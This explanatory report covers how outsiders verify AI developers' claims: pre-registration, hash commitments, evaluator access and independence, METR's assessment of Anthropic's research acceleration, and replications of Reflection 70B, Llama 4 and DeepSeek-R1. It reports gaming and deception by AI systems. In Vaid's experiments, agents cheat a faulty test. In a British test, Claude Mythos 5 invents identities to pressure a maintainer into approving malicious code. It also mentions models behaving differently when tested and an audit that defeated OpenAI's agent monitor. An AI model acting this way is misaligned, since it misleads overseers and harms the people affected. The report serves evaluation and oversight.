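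Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used pre-registration on a larger scale, in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. The protocol also included a prediction interval for each hypothesis, a range in which the result should fall. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition, a number set in advance so that Vaid could not add agents until a difference appeared.

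In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and flagged the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. The pooled analysis of the experiments came later, and Vaid treats only the registered tests as confirmatory.

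Vaid stored the preregistered protocols in the project's own repository and will release them when a journal publishes the article. Until then, outsiders can't compare the protocols with the results. Preregistration may have kept Vaid from reinterpreting the data, but readers can't yet verify that.

Written predictions also make it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. For the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 54 machine-learning experts predicted that AI tools would cut experienced programmers' working time by 38% on average, but the programmers took 19% longer with the tools.

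No AI company appears to have pre-registered the test behind a product announcement. First Proof, an outside effort, came close. Its organisers set the rules before running the systems and published every result, but the companies had promised nothing. A company that registered a launch test would risk having to publish a failure in launch week. Companies have also usually run the standard benchmarks many times during development, so a plan registered just before launch would constrain them very little. Registration would be more informative if the test used questions that the company had never used.

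### Publishing a fingerprint

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep a plan or a result private for a while. If they publish its hash first, they can prove later that they haven't changed it. A hash is the same kind of fingerprint that identifies software in an enclave. With the common method SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3.

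Suppose a company writes on Monday, "Our model will solve at least 6 of these 10 problems." It adds a long random number to the file and publishes only the file's hash. On Friday, after outsiders have marked the answers, it publishes the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches the one published on Monday. This works because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file. Without the random number, a rival could hash all eleven likely predictions, from 0 to 10, and see which one matched.

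First Proof's encrypted answers served a similar purpose. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a version that would have suited Vaid. The researchers filed their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry that recorded the time and kept the file sealed. They also recorded the file's hash and arranged to open the registration when they posted their results. An outside registry matters because a hash doesn't include a date. If the hash is only on the company's website, readers depend on the company for the date.

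### Sealed software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. It could not publish most of the evidence, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and attackers could exploit the rest. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks and promised to reveal each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, though they conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty".

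Anthropic later started a public ledger and reports that it held 7,349 hashes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each hash is computed from a file that describes one finding, including the affected project, the location of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company publishes the file once the disclosure period ends, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the ledger. Withdrawn and duplicate entries stay in the ledger, marked as such.

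Outsiders can also use the ledger to check whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. Garrity did this for the security company VulnCheck about three weeks after the ledger opened, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Ten findings were still undisclosed after the 90-day limit, although the policy allowed extensions. A FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April was missing, but it was on the dashboard by November.

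A revealed file that matches its hash proves that Anthropic had that exact file by the time outsiders first saw the hash. The "date committed" in the ledger is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can predate the hash. An archived copy of the ledger would give a firmer date.

The hash does not show that the flaw is real or that Claude found it without human help. People have to examine the flaws to confirm that they are real. By November, security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, and maintainers had fixed 629. Another 3,225 findings had gone to maintainers without the firms' review. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, so the number of hashes is a poor estimate of the number of separate flaws.

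A single hash also doesn't show how many other predictions someone committed to and dropped. The company in the example could publish eleven hashes under different names, one for each possible score, and open only the one that turned out to be right. Like failed attempts at a proof, dropped commitments matter little when the claim is only that a particular flaw exists, but they matter a great deal when a company claims to have predicted its model's score. To support that claim, the company would have to name one public list in advance and open every entry on it by a fixed date.

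## Access for third-party evaluators

Even when a company publishes a forecast and keeps to it, the company knows far more than its readers about how it got the result. A third-party evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's evidence, can narrow that gap. Its verdict deserves more trust if the developer shows it what it needs to see (access), if it can disappoint the developer without putting itself at risk (independence), and if it can tell the public what it found (the right to publish). Companies mostly announce the access, and readers may assume that the evaluator also has independence and the right to publish.

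Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, show that a company's right to block a review does not always limit what is published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August report on the dangers of its own models. The reviewers saw only the internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither, probably because it contained so little that the company wanted to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out about two weeks later and drew on eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

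First Proof's organisers had no more access to the companies' models than a paying customer has, but they could publish everything. Accenture, a consulting firm, will station evaluators inside Anthropic. They should see a great deal, but Anthropic will pay for the work.

### What each level of access can test

People use "access" for anything from an ordinary account to a desk in the developer's office.

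| Access | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | What customers can get the model to do | What unreleased models can do |
| Early version | A launch claim, before the launch | Whether the company releases the same model |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How the finished product behaves |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it | Whether the written reasoning matches the real computation |
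| Weights | Whether further training brings out more ability | How the company made the model |
| Internal data and staff | Costs, failed attempts, human help, the pace of progress | Whatever the company chose not to show |

The public service was enough for First Proof's purposes. It works less well for hazardous subjects, because a refusal to answer a question about viruses doesn't show whether the model could have answered it. Evaluators can find out by testing a version without safeguards. If they still can't get a dangerous answer from that version, ordinary users probably can't either.

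Visible reasoning is the text that a model writes before its final answer. GPT-5.2 recalled details of a software project's history in this text, a sign of contamination that a correct answer alone would not have revealed. In a 2026 exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models with their reasoning visible, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

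An evaluator with a model's weights can retrain the model or study its inner workings. A secure enclave can let an evaluator run the model without seeing its weights, which is enough to produce a score but not for most research that involves retraining or studying the model's internals.

Internal data matters most for checking claims about a company's work rather than its models. Anyone with OpenAI's logs could have counted the failed attempts that preceded the ten mathematical results of August 2026, but testing the model could not have shown that number.

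A developer can grant the access in one row of this table without granting the access in the rows above it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models during its eleven weeks there. METR could therefore compare Anthropic's account with the company's records, but not with results from its own tests.

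When evaluators get access also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on such tests. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that companies may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The argument is about safety, but it also applies to capability announcements about models that a company has no plans to release, because there may be no final version to test.

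### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Outsiders can hardly test this from public information because the answer depends on unreleased models and on how the company's researchers spend their time.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined training metrics, how much compute went to different parts of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

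The published assessment centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Internal access changed this estimate. METR learned when most employees got access to each unreleased model, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the earlier public estimate at about 1.7. He adds that with the released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

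The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

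Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. It gave little weight to an informal Slack poll in which employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment quickly may still have to wait for the training run.

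Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a republished Associated Press story, begins with a summary that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's comparison was with the 19 months up to October 2025, and it covered only well-specified tasks. These errors are smaller than the one in the Erdős affair, but they also overstate the finding.

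### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

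The public sentence may well have been true. If AI caused 80% of the increase that METR later estimated, and the causes add up, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. But a reader of the public sentence would not have guessed that the company thought a factor above two was plausible. Someone had to read both documents to discover this, because METR's own test of the index, a secret exam or a blind competition could not have exposed it.

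The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### A verdict without its grounds

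Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

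A reader can still learn from such a verdict, as a patient can from a doctor's reading of a scan. How much they learn depends on how likely the evaluator would have been to reach the same verdict if it were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that progress has sped up substantially, and a good evaluator reports such a speedup 90% of the time when it has happened and 10% of the time when it hasn't. If the evaluator reports one, the reader's estimate should rise to 90%.

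Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the evaluator has a blind spot and would announce an acceleration 90% of the time, whether or not one had occurred. The chance of a false announcement becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 3.5, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 78%. Published evidence would let other experts look for the blind spot. If the evidence isn't published, readers can only consider the evaluator's record, funding and relationships.

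The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The index results are public, along with the analysis choices that change them, so an expert who distrusts METR can still argue about whether the right figure is 1.4 or 1.9. The 80% estimate is harder to check because some of the evidence METR used to weigh competing explanations is missing. The analysis is also missing for one of the report's more alarming conclusions, which Mowshowitz summarises as METR seeing no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That conclusion probably warrants the least confidence.

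Anthropic decided what to redact, so the published evidence is not a neutral sample of what METR saw. It is hard to say which way this would bias a reader. A finding of rapid progress might please the company's investors and worry its regulators, and METR's right to flag important redactions makes it difficult for the company to distort the overall findings unnoticed. Mowshowitz took the redactions to mean that METR's full case was stronger than its public one. That is a reasonable inference about METR's opinion, but it requires trusting METR's judgement a second time.

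Commentary on the assessment adds little independent evidence. Several forecasters changed their predictions after reading it, but those who had not seen the redacted material were all responding to the same verdict. McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. He had presumably seen the redacted material, but he works for the company.

A second evaluator with the same access would help more. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors. METR could also publish a hash of its unredacted text. If the redacted details lost their commercial value in a year or two, Anthropic could release the full version, and readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

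### Money, friends and the next invitation

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

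*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can end its access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

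The published record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It found that the company's evidence did not adequately support the claim. The staff survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An evaluator that merely wanted to please its host would not have written this review. But the record doesn't rebut Gyges's point about revocable access, because a company could still drop a critic by not renewing the arrangement.

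Accenture has a plainer financial tie to Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the arrangement over five years. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said it would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said an evaluator needs independence, including freedom from financial or operational dependence on the company it evaluates, a standard Accenture meets poorly.

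OpenAI said in its November 2025 account of outside testing that it pays some assessors or gives them free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but the hope of another contract could still discourage criticism.

The developer also decides whom to invite and what to ask them. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but says the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. A company that picks honest evaluators can still steer them away from an awkward subject. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between building more capable models and safety work, but Anthropic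 dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Terms of confidentiality

Publication terms did not always limit readers as much as they did in November. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report in March, it counted five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. It thought that publishing the missing passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. In a joint exercise with four companies, METR wrote a private report for each, and the companies had a say in which non-public evidence it could use publicly.

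Anthropic's newer arrangement is more generous. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

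It is too soon to know how narrow the categories will be. Many details of how a company trains its models might count as information about architecture, and those are the details that matter for an assessment like November's. But if the company must name the category each time, readers can at least see which one it uses most.

Developers have reason to be careful about sharing secrets with evaluators, because each evaluator that holds them is another target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents at its own organisation that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked, but called the incidents near-misses.

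### When outsiders get less out of a model

Outside testers usually have less time, a smaller budget and less practice with the model than the developer's staff. They may therefore fail to bring out the model's best performance, a problem called under-elicitation.

If a company announces that its model can do a task and an outside evaluator gets the model to do it, it doesn't matter how skilled the evaluator was. If the evaluator fails, the company may have overstated its result or the evaluator may have used a weaker set-up. Both explanations were possible when Epoch AI could not match OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3.

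The same weakness favours the company when it claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. A tired evaluator with a poor harness may find nothing, and the company can cite the failure as outside confirmation. Apollo also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Longer access and a version without safeguards both help. Evaluators can also report how much effort they made, so that readers don't take three days of unsuccessful testing as proof that the model lacks the capability.

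Another solution is to let the developer run the test while outsiders check the method. OpenAI's 2025 account lists these reviews alongside independent tests and open-ended probing by subject experts. According to METR, its staff recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on the open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI followed up on them. This arrangement lets the developer's engineers use their own equipment to get the most out of the model. But the reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the agreed experiment and reported all of it, which brings back most of the problems that pre-registration addresses.

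Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A repeatable test would let a second team check whether the first had missed something.

### Government testers

Government institutes don't need money from the companies they evaluate, and they can handle secrets that a small non-profit can't. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings.

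A test of this kind can reveal behavior that nobody was measuring. Bot Mutiny reports, from Anthropic's account, that during a later British test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. No benchmark score would have included this behavior, which became public because both Anthropic and the institute were willing to discuss it.

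In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. The public knows little about the tests. The group Protect Democracy requested the records and then sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded with 132 pages, which Marcus thought revealed very little. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding details.

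American government testers may have good access to a model without needing a developer's fee, and still publish nothing that helps readers judge a launch announcement. If a company says that the government examined its model before release, readers still need to know what the examiners tested and whether they can disclose what they found. A government may also want its own country's companies to succeed, so its testers may have a stake in the result even if they take no money from the developer.

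### Audits of safety practice

Much of the recent argument about third parties concerns audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company does what it has promised. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, carried out a small audit of this kind. They spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. Although the exercise revealed a good deal about OpenAI's safeguards, it provided almost no evidence about whether the company's models can do what it claims in its announcements.

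AVERI, the institute that took part in Google's enclave test, wants such audits to become routine. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers would be able to see from the level how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the evidence must stay confidential, and they rely on deep access and professional standards to make the auditor's conclusions credible.

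Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with rules that thousands of accountants understand, but an AI auditor would often have to invent the rule first. If the evidence also stays private, other researchers can't learn from the case or improve the method.

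An auditor with confidential access can already check a clear claim, such as a promise to monitor all internal agents. When experts still disagree about what a measurement means, a confidential verdict settles little, and publishing the evidence is more valuable than certifying it. METR's estimate of research acceleration is mostly of this second kind, so its redactions are a serious loss. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) gives the general warning in its title.

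Without waiting for settled standards, Illinois passed SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to do so. Once audits are mandatory, a company can no longer avoid scrutiny by inviting no evaluators. It may still be able to choose a friendly auditor, as companies do in finance, where regulators limit the damage with conflict-of-interest rules and penalties for bad audits.

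An audit under such a law checks whether a company followed its safety rules, not whether its new model can, for example, prove theorems. But the company could easily cite the audit report in a product launch, and readers might take it as support for claims about performance. Auditors do need to assess a model's abilities when a safety rule takes effect at a certain level of ability, as with Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration. To find out whether Anthropic had followed that rule, METR first had to work out how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

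## Replication from released weights and public access

METR needed Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models. Once a developer has published a model's weights or sold access to it, anyone with enough money and skill can test it and publish the result without asking. People call this replication, but the word covers three exercises that support different claims.

| What outsiders do | What they need | Claim it can support |
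|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test on the same model | The weights or a paid account, and the original settings | The model gets the announced score |
| Put new questions to the same model | The weights or a paid account, and fresh questions | The model has the ability that the score was meant to measure |
| Retrain from the published method | Data, computing power and a full description of the method | The method produces such a model |

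### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced an open-weight model called Reflection 70B. In *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Davison quotes him as saying that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". Within days Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model it was supposedly built on.

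Shumer replied that a faulty upload had mixed the weights of several models in the public files, and that a version on private servers performed better (The Decoder, 2024). He then gave selected people access to a private version. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis could not reach the announced scores with that version either.

A faulty upload is a fair defence in principle, because testing one model's weights can't refute a claim about another. But the defence only works until the developer uploads the right files. Testers with private access also could not see which model was answering them, as they could have by running downloaded weights on their own computers. Users noticed replies that seemed to refer to Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI supplied the training data and ran the service, confirmed some of the odd behaviour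 but denied that the service had used Claude, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*.

Shumer apologised five days after the launch. By early October he had acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance*, 2024).

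### Llama 4's two versions

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and LMArena turns the votes into ratings. Maverick came second, but visitors had voted on a different version from the one people could download. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

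Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, did credit the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", but most readers would assume that a rating in a launch announcement belongs to the model being launched. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting moved that version only from second to fifth. Either the adjustment missed much of the effect or the two versions differed in other ways.

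The fall of 30 places looks worse than it may have been, because many models have similar ratings. On the Elo scale, which the Arena borrows from chess, the expected share of votes for a model that leads its opponent by *d* points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes, so a model can drop several places while losing only slightly more votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many benchmarks, ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking when Maverick was released.

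Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He blamed the uneven quality that users reported on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. That could explain why one service gave worse answers than another, but not the difference between second and 32nd, since Meta had entered a different model. (It had also tried 27 private variants on the Arena before the launch.)

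### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. Outsiders soon reran the tests. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, DeepSeek reported 71.5% and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. Others tested R1 on new tasks. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) describes a test on ScienceAgentBench, which asks models to analyse and visualise scientific data. R1 was among the best models at balancing ability with cost, though it was not the most accurate.

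Researchers also tried DeepSeek's training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began Open R1 to rebuild the missing parts. Gibney reports that by September researchers were applying the method to existing models and extending it beyond mathematics and coding. Most of this work used smaller models or models that were already trained, so it is stronger evidence that the method improves reasoning than that it produces a model as good as R1.

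In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which let others verify and improve its algorithms (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

DeepSeek said that training R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The company supplied these figures during Nature's review, and the January paper had not included them, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 512 chips, so the figure is at least plausible. It excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on R1's base model, according to Briefly's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*.

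The weights can't confirm the price because they are only the end product of training. The same file could come from one cheap run or from a run that followed fifty failures. Even the computation in the successful run is partly hidden. For the stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, a standard estimate is

computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Anyone can use the released files to count a model's active parameters, which are those it uses for each token (DeepSeek's base model has 37 billion), but the files don't include the number of training tokens. An outsider who retrained R1 for $294,000 would show that the price is possible, but not that DeepSeek paid it.

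Peer reviewers don't normally inspect invoices or computing logs either, so Nature's review made DeepSeek state a cost but didn't verify it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher writing in Springer Nature Communities, questions the DeepSeek paper's cost-efficiency claims and the review process, and recommends independent auditing.

### Eight developers and their own scores

Customers can rerun a test on a closed model through the developer's paid service. Epoch AI did this for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when it compared announced GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements. The comparison covered eight models, each from a different developer, including some with open weights. The announced scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above. For the four closed models, the announced scores were 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than Epoch AI's.

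Epoch AI used a one-sample z-test on each model. The test divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch AI's score, a measure of how far the score might be off by chance:

z = (announced score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

For Llama 4 Maverick, z = (69.8 − 67) / 2.8 = 1. At the usual 5% level, a gap is significant only if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight gaps was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

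That conclusion seems right for large exaggerations, but the test could easily miss small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it would flag an announced score only if the score were roughly 4 to 6 points too high. The standard errors are also about the size expected from the choice of the benchmark's 198 questions. That error mostly cancels out because Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so a test that still allows for it is lenient. Pooling the models helps a little, giving an average gap of 0.7 points in the developers' favour, with a 95% interval of about −1.2 to 2.5 if the errors are independent.

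For one of the eight, Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral had published no GPQA score for its model. GPQA is also easy to rerun, because multiple-choice questions need no tools and little budget. OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 was 15 points higher than the one Epoch AI later measured, and that test leaves far more room for differences in set-up than GPQA does.

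### Why honest reruns differ

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly. Its score on a single run will typically differ from 85% by √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging 16 runs reduces that to about 0.6. Real models get many questions right every time and others wrong every time, so their scores vary less than this.

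The choice of prompt can change a model's score by more than chance does. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, recommends prompting its open-weight model GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. Marking rules also affect scores. The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 on Artificial Analysis's index after the company began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Maverick gained only one point, so the old rule had distorted the comparison between the two.

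The index also changes. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave that model a score of 57 in July, while a table of the company's results from October gives it 44. The two scores presumably come from different versions of the index, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the model had become less capable.

Results can also differ because of how a model is hosted. A service may round the model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, or run the model with faulty software. CAISI tested a rounded version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's service, or another company's, might give different results.

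A closed model can also change without notice. Willison (2025) recorded that GPT-4o "got another update in ChatGPT" under the same name. If a rerun three months after a launch gives a lower score, outsiders can't tell whether the company exaggerated or has since changed the model. Downloaded weights stay the same, and testers can compare file hashes to confirm they all have the same version.

### New questions for the same weights

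If a model was trained on a benchmark's test questions, rerunning the benchmark on its released weights will reproduce the inflated score. For example, rerunning the MATH test on Schaeffer and colleagues' most contaminated models would only have repeated their high scores. Evaluators need new questions to expose the contamination.

CAISI (2026) did both kinds of test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It first reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA Diamond score from the weights, to check that it had set the model up properly. It then ran a suite of benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, including two whose questions are not public. These were CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

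| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | No | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's published scores could all be accurate and still give the wrong impression of how the model compares with others.

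CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and agreed that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

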